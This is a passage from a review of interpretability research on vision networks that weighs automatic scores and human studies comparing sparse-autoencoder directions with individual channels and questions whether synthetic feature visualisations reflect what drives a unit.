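In each of the five CLIP layers that Pach and colleagues tested, the best and worst channels both scored 0.01. This is probably because nearly every image has a substantial weight for every channel, which brings the score close to the average similarity of two arbitrary photographs. That is more likely than hundreds of channels being equally polysemantic. The SAEs had about 20 active codes per image, so most images have no weight for a typical code. A fairer baseline would make the channels as sparse as the SAE codes, for example by keeping only each channel's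 highest activations.

### What the two scores do with the hard cases

The table shows the results one would expect for the three hard cases.

| Direction | Does one description predict the responses? | Interpretability index with LPIPS | MonoSemanticity score with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round things | Yes | Low | Low |
| A dog's face at any angle | Yes | Middling | High |
| Parrots, with mixed weak responses | Only the strong ones | High | Low |

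For the parrot direction, the index uses only the five strongest images, which all show parrots. The MonoSemanticity score also counts the weak responses, of which there may be many. If ten parrot images have a rescaled activation of 1 and a hundred unrelated images have 0.2, pairs of parrot images carry only about a tenth of the total weight, and the score would be 0.09 with the similarities from the previous example.

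Both scores are likely to be too low for a code that responds to round things, because they measure overall resemblance and clocks do not resemble oranges. A code for all plants could likewise be perfectly monosemantic and score low. An experiment with a Matryoshka SAE supports this for the MonoSemanticity score. This kind of SAE has nested groups of codes, each trained to reconstruct the activations without the codes outside it, so the smallest group tends to learn broad patterns. Pach and colleagues trained one on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. The three codes in the smallest group averaged 0.06, while the codes found only in the largest group averaged 0.24 and tended to respond to narrower branches of the tree of life.

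### Sparsity and agreement with people

Sparser SAEs scored higher. Pach and colleagues varied the number of active codes per image in SAEs on CLIP's last layer, with these results.

| Active codes per image | Average score | Variance captured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 31% |
| 10 | 0.19 | 61% |
| 20 | 0.16 | 67% |
| 50 | 0.07 | 75% |

The SAE with the highest average reconstructs the activations worst. With a single active code, an SAE sorts images into groups much as K-means does, and K-means also had the highest scores in the CIFAR-10 experiment. Scores that reward similar images favour dictionaries that sort images into groups over those that describe an image as a combination of patterns.

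To compare the score with human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two units and asked which set looked more similar and focused on the same thing. The study had 71 participants and covered 1,000 pairs, each decided by a majority of three answers. People agreed with the score in 79 per cent of cases. Agreement was 56 per cent when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1 and above 90 per cent when they differed by more than 0.5.

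When the SAE has as many codes as the layer has channels, the average code scores about 0.15 higher than the average channel. For differences between 0.1 and 0.2, people agreed with the score only 66 per cent of the time. The study is therefore good evidence that large differences in score match human judgement, but weak evidence for a difference of about 0.15. Participants saw only the images with the strongest responses, so the study also did not test whether images with weak responses fit the same description.

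Changing the encoder changed the scores, but SAE codes still scored higher than channels. With a small CLIP model in place of DINOv2, the average channel in the last layer scored 0.48, and the averages for Matryoshka SAEs of different sizes were between 0.54 and 0.62. Pach and colleagues also found that codes scored higher than channels in SigLIP, another vision-language model. These checks do not address the problem with how the score weights dense channels, because that weighting does not depend on the encoder.

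### Do larger dictionaries just have more units to choose from?

Reports on dictionaries often highlight the best directions. A larger dictionary is more likely to contain an exceptional direction, even if its typical direction is no better. Pach and colleagues' results for Matryoshka SAEs on CLIP's last layer distinguish improvement in the best directions from improvement in the typical one.

| Units | Best score | Average score | Worst score |
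|---|---|---|---|
| Channels | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| SAE, expansion factor 1 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| SAE, factor 4 | 0.89 | 0.23 | −0.03 |
| SAE, factor 16 | 0.91 | 0.19 | −0.07 |
| SAE, factor 64 | 1.00 | 0.13 | −0.12 |

The smallest SAE has as many codes as there are channels, so the number of units cannot explain the gap between their scores. About 90 per cent of that SAE's codes scored higher than the channels. Beyond an expansion factor of 4, however, the best score rises while the average and worst scores fall, as expected when drawing more units from a widely spread population. The perfect score at a factor of 64 may not mean much, since a code active on only two nearly identical photographs would score close to 1.

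Larger dictionaries contained more high-scoring codes in total, and these were rarely obvious duplicates. In a dictionary with a factor of 16, only about 16,000 of 75 million pairs of codes shared any of their top 16 photographs. Several codes could still represent the same pattern without sharing any of these photographs, because a common pattern appears in far more than 16 photographs.

Klindt and colleagues also combined channels by hand, adding every possible pair of the 256 channels and comparing the index of each sum with that of the better channel in the pair. Most sums scored lower, although a good fraction scored higher. The two examples they illustrate are the best of 32,640 pairs, so the clear pictures are not typical of what adding two channels produces.

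### Matching codes to human labels

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared codes with labels people gave to photographs. The labels covered 312 attributes of birds, such as the pattern on the breast, and 80 kinds of object in everyday scenes. For each label, they looked for the code whose set of active photographs best matched the labelled set. They measured the match with the F1 score, which is 1 if the two sets are the same and falls with every missed photograph and false alarm.

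They also let a label match a group of up to three codes, counting the group as active if any of its codes was. This works when an SAE has split an attribute into cases, such as striped bellies on small birds and on large ones. It fails when one code stands for stripes and another for bellies, because a bird with a plain belly would also activate the group. Groups matched the labels better than single codes in every type of SAE tested, so one labelled pattern often corresponds to several directions.

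With this method, a larger dictionary scores better partly by chance, because there are more codes to match with the labels. Klotz and colleagues measured this effect by scoring untrained SAEs of different sizes, then subtracted the chance scores from those of the trained SAEs. On birds, the remaining advantage peaked at 512 codes for BatchTopK SAEs, 256 for Matryoshka SAEs and 2,048 for TopK SAEs. On everyday scenes, it generally kept growing with dictionary size or levelled off.

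A match can still arise by coincidence. If most striped birds in a dataset sit on branches, a code for branches will match the label "striped". Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of photographs that differed in one attribute, such as a solid or spotted breast, or the presence of an object. The matched codes should switch on when an edit adds the attribute and off when an edit removes it. The score, called TAPAScore, is the difference between the codes' average change when the attribute is added and their average change when it is removed.

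As TopK dictionaries grew, their codes matched the bird labels better, but their responses to the edits got much worse after an early peak. On everyday scenes, most types of SAE did worse on the edits beyond roughly 1,000 codes, while Matryoshka SAEs improved up to 2,048. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size. The best size probably depends on the data, since they trained each SAE only on the dataset it was tested on, and a collection of birds has less variety than ImageNet. Some of the edits were also flawed. In a blind check, people rejected about one in ten of the bird pairs that had passed an automatic filter, although they checked every pair of everyday scenes before the final test.

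Klotz and colleagues also used untrained SAEs to test other scores. The MonoSemanticity score, averaged over all codes, was nearly the same for trained SAEs, untrained SAEs and random activations, while TAPAScore dropped to nearly zero for untrained SAEs and random activations. An untrained SAE has random directions but still produces sparse codes, so a high MonoSemanticity score may come partly from sparsity rather than well-chosen directions. This adds to the doubt about the comparison with dense channels. Scoring an untrained SAE on the activations that Pach and colleagues used would show how much of the score comes from sparsity.

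Klotz and colleagues do not include channels in their main comparisons. Their other baseline, a set of classifiers trained on the labels, recovered the attributes much better than any SAE did. The activations therefore contain the information, but no single code or small group of codes isolates it. Scoring channels in the same way would require choosing a threshold above which a channel counts as active. The labels also limit what the method can find, since a direction for round things would match nothing on a list of bird attributes.

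### Predicting activations from captions

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a description predicts a unit's responses, using a method adapted from research on language models.

1. Divide each image into a 4 by 4 grid, and have a vision-language model, LLaVA, write a caption for every cell.
2. Give a language model the captions and the code's activations for five strongly activating images, and ask it what the code responds to.
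3. Give the language model this explanation and the captions for ten other images, five of which activate the code strongly and five of which are random. Ask it to predict the activation in each cell.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

A direction for round things could score well here, because the captions describe shapes as well as colours and textures. Weak responses also count, at least in the cells of the ten test images.

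Across 27 combinations of SAE, vision model and dataset, the average correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. In the one combination where Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions, the average fell from 0.35 to about zero, so the predictions depend on what the captions describe. A low correlation may mean either that the code is polysemantic or that the captions left out the relevant detail.

In a small user study, sixteen people did the same task for two codes, one for branches and one for water. Over 14 images, the language model's scores correlated with theirs at 0.62, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. This suggests that the same images were hard for both people and the language model to predict. Two codes are far too few to show that the method ranks codes by how interpretable they are to people.

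The method also ranked SAEs differently from the MonoSemanticity score. The SAE with the highest average correlation, 0.43, had an average MonoSemanticity score of only 0.001, while the SAE with the highest MonoSemanticity score, 0.106, had a correlation of 0.16. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single metric is sufficient. Part of the disagreement may come from the formula's printed denominator, which would produce the lowest scores for the sparsest SAEs. Chiaburu and colleagues found this pattern, whereas Pach and colleagues found the opposite. Chiaburu and colleagues also trained their SAEs on patches instead of whole-image vectors, so their scores are hard to compare with those of Pach and colleagues.

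The main results include no scores for channels, so they cannot show whether descriptions predict the activations of directions better than those of channels. The method could be applied to channels with little change.

### Comparisons that need no image encoder

A score that uses an image encoder can favour units that group images the way the encoder does. LPIPS and the MonoSemanticity score both have this weakness. The captions have it indirectly, because LLaVA processes images with CLIP's encoder. Human labels avoid the problem, but Klotz and colleagues used them to compare SAEs with one another.

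Klindt and colleagues compared directions with channels using two versions of their image-choosing program that had no encoder. One version measured the similarity of images by their average colour, the other by whether they had the same CIFAR-10 label. Both versions were more accurate at predicting which image would activate a K-means direction than which would activate a channel. This advantage remained when the program chose between images with middling activations, so it did not depend only on extreme cases.

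The advantage was largest for colour similarity, which even a network with random weights can preserve, and smallest for labels. It was measured in one early layer of a network trained on small images. For later layers and for SAEs on vision transformers, the published automatic comparisons with channels rely on an encoder and on a score that treats dense and sparse units differently.

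## Human tests of directions against channels

Several studies measure how well people can predict or describe a unit's responses instead of using automatic scores. The main comparison of directions with channels uses a task that researchers originally designed to test whether synthetic visualisations of channels help people more than photographs do.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested channels of InceptionV1. In each trial, a participant saw one panel of images that activated a channel strongly and another of images that activated it very little. The participant then picked which of two new photographs also activated the channel strongly, so guessing would be right half the time.

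When the panels contained synthetic images made with the method from *Feature Visualization*, participants were right 82 ± 4 per cent of the time. They were more accurate, faster and more confident with photographs, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline. This was true in most layers, for experts and lay people, and for channels picked by hand or at random. With a single synthetic image for reference, accuracy fell to 65 ± 5 per cent, again lower than with a single photograph.

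The synthetic images therefore carry information about a channel, but less than photographs do for this task. The task suits photographs because participants also choose between photographs. If a channel responds to boat hulls, a participant who has seen photographs of boats on water and thinks the channel responds to water will still choose correctly, because the correct photograph also contains water. A synthetic image of a hull without water doesn't give participants that extra cue.

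*Local vs distributed representations* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) reviews a 2021 follow-up that is less open to this objection. Participants predicted how an intervention, such as covering part of a photograph, would change a channel's response. Covering the water, for example, would not affect the hull channel. Synthetic images helped people with this task, but not significantly more than exemplar photographs did.

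In *Scale alone does not improve mechanistic interpretability in vision models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used the original task to test nine models, with 80 channels per model. According to *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, they concluded that more capable models are not necessarily more interpretable.

High accuracy in this task does not require a monosemantic unit. For example, the panel for the GoogLeNet channel that responds to both cats and cars might show five cats and four cars. If the correct answer is a cat, a participant only has to notice that it resembles the cats in the panel. The task measures whether the images that activate a unit most strongly help people recognise another such image, and they often do even when the unit is polysemantic.

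### Right answers by elimination

Participants can also choose correctly by working out what a unit does not respond to. If the weak images show monkeys and one of the two photographs shows a monkey, the other is probably the right answer, whatever the unit responds to.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* measured how much this helps. It ran the task with two of the networks from the 2023 study, but replaced each channel's strongest images with images from the middle of its ranking, around position 25,000 out of 50,000. These images reveal little about what activates the channel, so anyone relying on them should be right about half the time.

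| Network | Participants | Accuracy with middling images | 95% confidence interval | Accuracy with the strongest images (2023 study) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62 | 60.0% | 58.1–62.0% | 83% |
| ViT-B/32, a vision transformer | 46 | 53.6% | 51.3–55.9% | 80% |

ResNet-50 has the higher raw accuracy, but it is only 23 points above its baseline, while ViT-B/32 is 26 points above its own. A ranking by raw accuracy can therefore depend on how easy the wrong answer is to eliminate.

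The same could happen when researchers compare two kinds of unit within one network. Elimination might be easier for directions than for channels, or the reverse. This control covered only channels, so it provides no baseline for directions.

### Directions made from single channels

The largest human comparison of directions with channels appears in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of *Local vs distributed representations*. The revised paper reports three experiments with 481 participants in total. Two used ResNet50 and one used VGG16, an older convolutional network.

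In each network, the researchers paired each of 80 channels with a direction derived from it. The ResNet50 channels came from 43 layers.

1. Find the 300 photographs in ImageNet's validation set that activate the channel most.
2. Apply CRAFT's factorisation to the layer's activations for these photographs, with ten directions.
3. Note which of the ten directions is most active for each photograph, and keep the one that comes first most often.
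4. Rank photographs by how strongly they activate that direction, and build the panels from this ranking.

Suppose 180 of a channel's 300 photographs show cats and the other 120 show cars. The channel's panel would show both. The factorisation would probably find at least one direction for cats and one for cars, and the rule in step 3 would tend to keep a cat direction, whose panel would show only cats.

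Each participant completed 40 trials, each with a different unit, and saw either only channels or only directions. For channels, the strong panel contained nine photographs drawn at random from the top 150, and the weak panel contained nine from the bottom 20. The researchers prepared ten versions of each unit's trial, so the results do not depend on a single set of photographs.

| Experiment | Directions | Channels | Difference |
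|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 83.5% | 78.8% | 4.7 points |
| ResNet50, matched image categories | 85.1% | 76.2% | 8.9 points |
| VGG16 | 81.5% | 77.1% | 4.4 points |

People did better with directions than with channels in all three experiments. For ResNet50, *Local vs distributed representations* gives confidence intervals of about ±1.5 points around each average, based on 138 people in the first experiment and 133 in the second. In its regressions, which allow for differences between participants and between units, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.6 times as high for directions in the first experiment (p = 0.04) and 2.5 times as high in the second (p < 0.001).

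The differences look small partly because the usable range of accuracy is narrower than 0 to 100 per cent. If people could reach 60 per cent by elimination for both kinds of unit, participants in the first experiment would have gained 47 per cent of the remaining 40 percentage points with channels and 59 per cent with directions. But participants also did fairly well with channels, answering correctly almost four times in five, so most channels' strongest images clearly have something recognisable in common.

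Accuracy also varies between studies. The 2023 study reported 83.0 per cent for ResNet50 channels, which is close to the score for directions here and 4.2 points above the score for channels. The two studies used slightly different channels and different participants. A researcher therefore could not establish an advantage for directions by comparing their score with an older figure for channels.

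### Matching the image categories

The second ResNet50 experiment made elimination harder. For each trial, the researchers noted the ImageNet categories of the strongly activating photographs. They then searched the 400 weakest photographs for ten with the same mix of categories, nine for the weak panel and one as the wrong answer. If they could not find ten, they moved to broader categories, for example from a breed of dog to dogs in general. They could move up as many as three levels.

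With matching, accuracy fell for channels and rose slightly for directions, which gave directions a larger lead. If directions had done better in the first experiment only because elimination was easier for them, matching should have reduced that lead. This result is the best evidence that the lead comes from the strong panel and not from the contrast between the panels.

The matching was incomplete. Some trials were matched only at a broad level, and the researchers found trials in which the categories still revealed the answer. The lead rose from 4.7 to 8.9 points, but the difference between the two experiments was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). It is therefore safer to conclude that the lead survives matching than that matching increases it.

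### Deeper layers and the ranking of networks

The advantage of directions over channels grew with depth. In the last of ResNet50's four blocks of layers, directions led by 8.2 points without matching and by 17.1 points with it. Channels in this block often respond strongly to some classes and not at all to others, so people could often answer by looking at the class when there was no matching.

One explanation for the trend is that late channels are more polysemantic, so separating them into directions helps more. Another is that photographs of the same class have similar activations in late layers, so each direction fitted to the 300 photographs tends to pick out one kind of object and its panel looks uniform. Either would make the panels for late directions easier to understand, but only the first requires channels to combine several patterns that the network distinguishes.

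Colin and colleagues also argue that tests on channels can hide differences between networks, because ResNet50 is more interpretable than VGG16 only when people see directions. The averages support this if ResNet50's results come from the test with matched categories. ResNet50 then leads by 3.6 points for directions (85.1 against 81.5 per cent), and VGG16 leads by 0.9 points for channels (77.1 against 76.2 per cent). The reversal is weak evidence, since 0.9 points is less than the margin of error for either ResNet50 average. With the unmatched results, ResNet50 leads for both directions and channels.

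The proposed explanation is that ResNet50's directions line up less closely with its channels than VGG16's do, so testing channels understates how clear ResNet50's patterns are. Colin and colleagues describe this as consistent with more superposition in ResNet50, but the effect would be the same if the patterns were simply rotated away from the channel axes.

### How much depends on the choice of directions

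A dictionary of ten directions fitted to one channel's 300 strongest photographs is much narrower in scope than an SAE with thousands of codes for a whole layer. The experiment therefore tests only whether dividing up the photographs that activate a channel produces a group that people find easier to recognise than the whole set. Klindt and colleagues' results for untrained networks suggest that some improvement is likely even if the groups don't reflect anything the network has learned. Repeating the human experiment on an untrained ResNet50 would show how much of the directions' advantage over channels comes from grouping alone.

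The researchers tested only the most common of the ten directions. They chose it for how common it was, not how clear, so they did not select for the result they wanted. But some of the other nine may have been hard to interpret, and anyone using the dictionary to explain the channel would have to make sense of those as well.

An appendix to the 2024 version describes another rule, which kept the direction that came first most often across 2,900 photographs instead of 300. Directions chosen this way had no significant advantage over channels (p = 0.16). The researchers tested both rules on people and then, after further analysis, used the 300-photograph rule for the remaining experiments. The first experiment's p-value of 0.04 is weaker evidence than it seems, because it comes from the more successful of the two rules. The matched experiment is more convincing because it tested the chosen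 rule on new trials.

The strong panels only show images from the top of a unit's ranking, so the parrot direction from the previous section would do very well even though its weak responses are mixed. Colin and colleagues accept this limitation, describing their measure as the visual coherence of a set of images and a loose proxy for interpretability. Bricken and colleagues covered the whole range of activations when they compared directions with channels in a language model, but a single researcher scored all 162 units.

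### Ratings of directions from whole-layer dictionaries

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* compares channels with directions from SAEs. The researchers trained each SAE on a whole layer using all of ImageNet, which avoids the problem of tiny dictionaries. They randomly sampled 640 visualisations per layer from both kinds of unit. Raters, who did not know which kind they were looking at, judged whether each unit was interpretable ("yes" scored 1, "maybe" 0.5 and "no" 0) and gave a brief reason.

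The researchers did the rating themselves and recruited 16 undergraduate and graduate students with no special knowledge of the field, who each spent about two hours rating. Both groups rated directions significantly higher than channels in every layer. Scores were higher in early and late layers than in the middle, where some directions seemed to represent things that took effort to recognise, such as the gap between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene.

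The researchers showed the patches that activated each unit most alongside the usual whole photographs, because a direction in an early layer may be active at a single patch, and a whole photograph gives little idea of which one. They also included class labels and the classes that the unit seemed to promote, which were most useful in late layers. One early direction responded to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fitted neatly inside a patch. Whole photographs alone would probably have made it look uninterpretable.

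Random sampling makes this study better evidence about typical directions than a collection of selected examples. However, the channels appear to be coordinates of the residual stream, which lacks a privileged basis, so the result is weaker evidence about channels in a convolutional network or in a transformer's MLP blocks.

When a rater answers "yes", their explanation also remains untested, because nobody checks whether it predicts the unit's response to a new image.

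### Pointing and describing

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* replaces the forced choice with two tasks in which participants have no wrong answer to eliminate. The study covers six vision transformers. Two are supervised models, trained on labelled images, and four are general-purpose foundation models (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP). The researchers trained a TopK SAE with 38 active codes on the patches of each model's last or second-to-last layer. The SAE had 3,840 codes for the small supervised model and 7,680 for each of the others.

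The researchers took 559 photographs from different categories and, for each photograph, selected the three directions that contributed most to a classifier's prediction. This gave between 545 and 1,305 distinct directions per model. The scores therefore describe directions that matter for classification, not a random sample of the dictionary.

For each direction, participants saw a MACO picture, nine photographs that strongly activated the direction, and a heatmap for each photograph. In the pointing task, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the direction to respond. In the describing task, they wrote a short description of the direction and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

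#### Scoring a click

To score a click, the researchers computed a heatmap of the direction's response to the new photograph. Let p be the share of pixels whose heatmap values are no higher than the value at the click, and m the corresponding share for the heatmap's mean value. The score is

s = 0.5 · p/m if p < m, and

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise.

A click on a pixel with the mean value scores 0.5, and a click on the brightest pixel scores 1. Suppose a direction responds to a small object, so 80 per cent of the heatmap's pixels are below the mean and m is 0.8. A click on a pixel brighter than 90 per cent of the heatmap then scores 0.75, and a click on a pixel brighter than 40 per cent scores 0.25.

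Random clicks on this heatmap would average 0.35, not the 0.5 that the researchers treat as the score expected by chance. Four in five would land on pixels below the mean and average 0.25, and the rest would average 0.75. Random clicks would average 0.5 on a heatmap with half its pixels below the mean. The scale is therefore stricter for directions that respond to small regions.

People also don't click at random. Someone who always clicked on the main object in a photograph would score well for any direction that responds to main objects. A control with uninformative panels, like the one in the forced-choice task, would measure how much this habit contributes to the scores.

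#### Scoring a description

Plausibility measures how well a description matches crops of the nine photographs, using CLIP to compare them. The researchers estimate that a description of an unrelated direction would score about 0.19. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same direction are, using a language model that compares sentences. Unlike the pointing task, both measures depend on another network to compute similarity.

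The table gives the scores, with the pointing score as a percentage.

| Model | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, small | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Supervised, base size | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

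The base-size supervised model scored higher on all three measures of interpretability than the four foundation models, which are about the same size. Plausibility varies little between models, but the supervised model still scored higher than the foundation models when six other networks were used for scoring in place of CLIP. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) report the same gap in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, a conference paper that uses the pointing task.

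Models whose directions responded to small, confined regions tended to have higher pointing scores, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean an identical order). A small bright region gives people a clear idea of where to click, and the stricter scale for small regions should weaken this pattern. But with only six models, many other differences between them could explain the correlation.

People's confidence predicted their accuracy poorly. They were most confident about DINOv2's directions, yet DINOv2 came last in pointing and agreement and second to last in plausibility. This is a reason to be cautious about any study that asks people whether they understand a unit without testing them, including the ratings in the residual replacement paper.

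#### No comparison with channels

The main study did not test channels, so a high score for one model is not evidence that its directions are clearer than its channels. The study used SAE directions on the assumption that they are monosemantic, but the scores vary enough to question this. If every direction responded to one recognisable pattern, it would be surprising for people to do so much worse with DINOv2's directions than with a supervised model's.

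An appendix describes a pilot study that collected judgements on 80 DINOv2 units, which scored 0.56 on average. The appendix calls these units neurons, but the main text calls them features, its usual word for SAE directions. Even if the units were channels, comparing their score with DINOv2's 0.71 in the main study would be unsafe, because the main study used directions selected for their importance to classification and reports a median rather than an average.

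The pointing task would suit a direct comparison of directions and channels, since participants have no second photograph to rule out. The researchers could show the same kinds of picture for channels from the same layer and score the clicks in the same way.

### Synthetic pictures in the comparison

Neither the three experiments with 481 participants nor the residual replacement paper tests how useful synthetic visualisations of directions are. The paper's researchers considered optimised images but left them out because earlier studies had found them less helpful than photographs and harder to interpret in vision transformers. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* shows people a MACO picture of each direction, but always alongside photographs and heatmaps, so the picture's effect cannot be separated from theirs.

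The closest test is an experiment in *Local vs distributed representations* that used ResNet50 with matched categories, but replaced four of the nine photographs in each panel with MACO pictures. The analysis covers 122 people. This experiment is not one of the three in the 2026 version.

| Panels | Directions | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Nine photographs | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| Five photographs and four MACO pictures | 80.0% | 74.1% |

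Directions still led, by 5.9 points (p = 0.01). But people could have ignored the MACO pictures and relied on the five photographs, which would probably have favoured directions anyway. The result therefore does not establish whether the synthetic pictures of directions are clearer than those of channels.

Overall, participants did significantly worse with the mixed panels than with photographs alone. The MACO pictures may have misled them, but the mixed panels also had four fewer photographs, and switching between two very different kinds of image takes effort, which the researchers suggest as one explanation. Testing panels of five photographs without MACO pictures would have separated these possibilities.

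The effect also depended on depth. Overall, directions' lead over channels shrank from 8.9 points with photographs alone to 5.9 with mixed panels. In the last block it grew from 17.1 to 18.9, so it must have shrunk in the earlier blocks. Late directions may be easier to recognise in a synthetic picture because they more often correspond to objects, but the experiment did not examine this.

None of these studies compared the synthetic pictures alone, which would require showing one group only MACO pictures of channels and another only MACO pictures of directions. The evidence that people understand directions better than channels therefore comes from photographs, or from panels made up mostly of photographs.

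## Whether the picture shows what drives the direction

People can easily recognise what a panel of photographs shows and still draw the wrong conclusion about the unit. A picture is faithful, by a stricter standard, if someone who has seen it can predict how strongly the unit will respond to new real images and how that response will change if the images are edited. Predicting the changes is harder, because boats are usually photographed on water, so someone who mistakes a hull channel for a water channel will still be right about most unedited photographs of boats.

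### Testing both kinds of prediction

Gu and colleagues designed their prediction test to be hard to pass using patterns that merely occur together. The two photographs in each pair have encoder vectors more alike than those of 99 per cent of random pairs, yet the lower code is less than 15 per cent of the higher one. A boat on a lake might be paired with an empty lake, so knowing that a direction tends to be active near water would not help.

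When GPT-5.6-Terra saw only the top photographs and heatmaps, it beat chance but was right on at most three quarters of the pairs. The usual panel for an SAE direction therefore leaves much about the direction unpredicted, although some of the errors may come from GPT-5.6-Terra rather than the panel. The test also excluded directions with more than a fifth of their activation on backgrounds, and panels may be even less helpful for those.

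Prediction also shows differences that simpler scores do not. Gu and colleagues had 200 directions described from four combinations of evidence. A CLIP score for how well the descriptions matched the active regions varied only from 0.202 to 0.204, while the accuracy of predictions made from the same kinds of description ranged from 62.9 to 67.3 per cent.

*LINE* (2026), a method that describes channels in words, includes a test with edited photographs. An image generator removed the object named in the description and kept the rest of the scene. Removing a volcano brought one ResNet50 channel's activation close to zero, and removing a steam train did the same for another channel. In these photographs, the activations depended on the object or on something the generator removed with it. The edits do not show which property of the volcano mattered, and two illustrated cases cannot show how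 often the descriptions are right. Klotz and colleagues apply the same idea to SAE codes, but their edited photographs test human labels instead of pictures.

### Judging a unit by its strongest images

*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, warns that the nine images that activate a unit most strongly may show only one of several patterns it responds to. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which names channels automatically, found that its names were quite a good fit for photographs from the top 0.1 per cent of a channel's ranking. Photographs sampled from the top 1 and 5 per cent began to show rather different things, especially when the name referred to an object rather than a colour.

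Part of this decline is unavoidable. Each class makes up 0.1 per cent of ImageNet's validation set, so even a perfect detector of one class must have images from other classes in the rest of its top 1 per cent. How strongly the channel responds to those images matters more, and a ranking does not show that.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a channel's effect on the network comes from the images that activate the channel most strongly. They set each channel of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded the change in accuracy and loss on each validation photograph. The table shows the strongest images' share of the total effect, averaged over all channels.

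| Strongest images included | Share of the channel's total effect |
|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% |
| 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| 2% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 31.4% |
| 50% | 77.5% |

If every photograph had the same effect, the two columns would match. A photograph in the top 15 has almost nine times the average effect, but the 15 together account for very little of the total effect. One channel activates strongly for snow and skiing and more weakly for dog-like animals, so a panel of its strongest images would not show the animals.

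Oikarinen and Weng address this by describing a channel as a weighted sum of concepts, fitted to its whole range of activations. The snow channel's description starts with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. To test a description, they use a separate model to estimate how likely each concept is to appear in a new photograph. The weighted sum of these estimates is the predicted activation, and the description's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

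The percentages in the table do not apply to SAE codes. A ReLU channel's average over all positions is above zero for most photographs, whereas a typical code is zero for most photographs and can affect the output only for the others. But the same mistake is possible among the photographs that activate a code. Suppose a code is between 8 and 10 for 40 photographs of parrots, and between 1 and 3 for 400 photographs of unrelated things. The nine photographs with the highest values all show parrots, although ten out of eleven photographs that activate the code do not.

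A random sample of the active photographs would show the mixture but might contain no parrots. Sampling equally from each activation interval, as Gorton did, would show parrots at high activations and the mixture at lower ones. Someone who saw these photographs could predict a high code for a new parrot photograph, and would know that they can infer little about an image's content from a code of 2.

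### Does the network process synthetic pictures like photographs?

Synthetic pictures lie outside the range of real photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed that someone with access to a network can modify it so that its synthetic pictures are unrelated to how its units respond to photographs. They then examined an unmodified InceptionV1.

They chose ten of its output units, each of which stands for a known class, and made ten pictures for each with the method from *Feature Visualization*. If a picture of "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, they argue, it should activate much the same channels on its way through the network as photographs of cats do. For each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations for two images, and averaged it over three kinds of pair:

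- two photographs of the same class (s_same)
- two photographs of different classes (s_diff)
- a photograph and a synthetic picture of the same class (s_pic).

They then put the results on a common scale,

(s_pic − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff).

A score of 1 means the picture is as similar to photographs of its class as they are to one another, and a score of 0 means it is no more similar to them than a photograph of another class would be. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 between two photographs of cats, 0.3 between a photograph of a cat and one of an aeroplane, and 0.35 between a photograph of a cat and the picture for "cat". The score is then 0.25.

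The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures led to the same conclusion.

The low scores in the earliest layers are the least worrying because those layers respond to edges and colours, which a picture could get wrong while still showing the right object. Photographs of one class also have little in common at that stage, so the scale divides by a small number. The low scores in the middle layers matter more because channels there respond to textures and parts of objects, which a good picture of a cat ought to include.

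Geirhos and colleagues considered whether the pictures fail only because they are unusual images. They took two collections of photographs that differ from ImageNet, one of which shares no classes with it, and measured how similarly the network processes photographs of the same class within each collection. In most layers, this similarity was still much higher than the similarity between pictures and photographs. This control is weaker than it seems because it compares unusual photographs with one another, and the network could process two unusual photographs alike but differently from ordinary ones. For the collection that shares ImageNet's classes, comparing its photographs with ImageNet's would have matched the original test more closely.

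A picture can also fail this check and still pass the prediction test. A line drawing of a cat would probably activate the middle layers quite differently from a photograph, yet anyone who saw it could predict the response of a cat detector. Borowski and colleagues' experiment showed that synthetic pictures do support some predictions. Conversely, Geirhos and colleagues point out that a misleading picture can pass the check. If a unit responds to grass and its picture shows realistic cows on grass, the network will process the picture much like a photograph, but a viewer may conclude that the unit detects cows. Exemplar photographs pass automatically and can mislead in the same way.

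#### Pictures fitted to photographs

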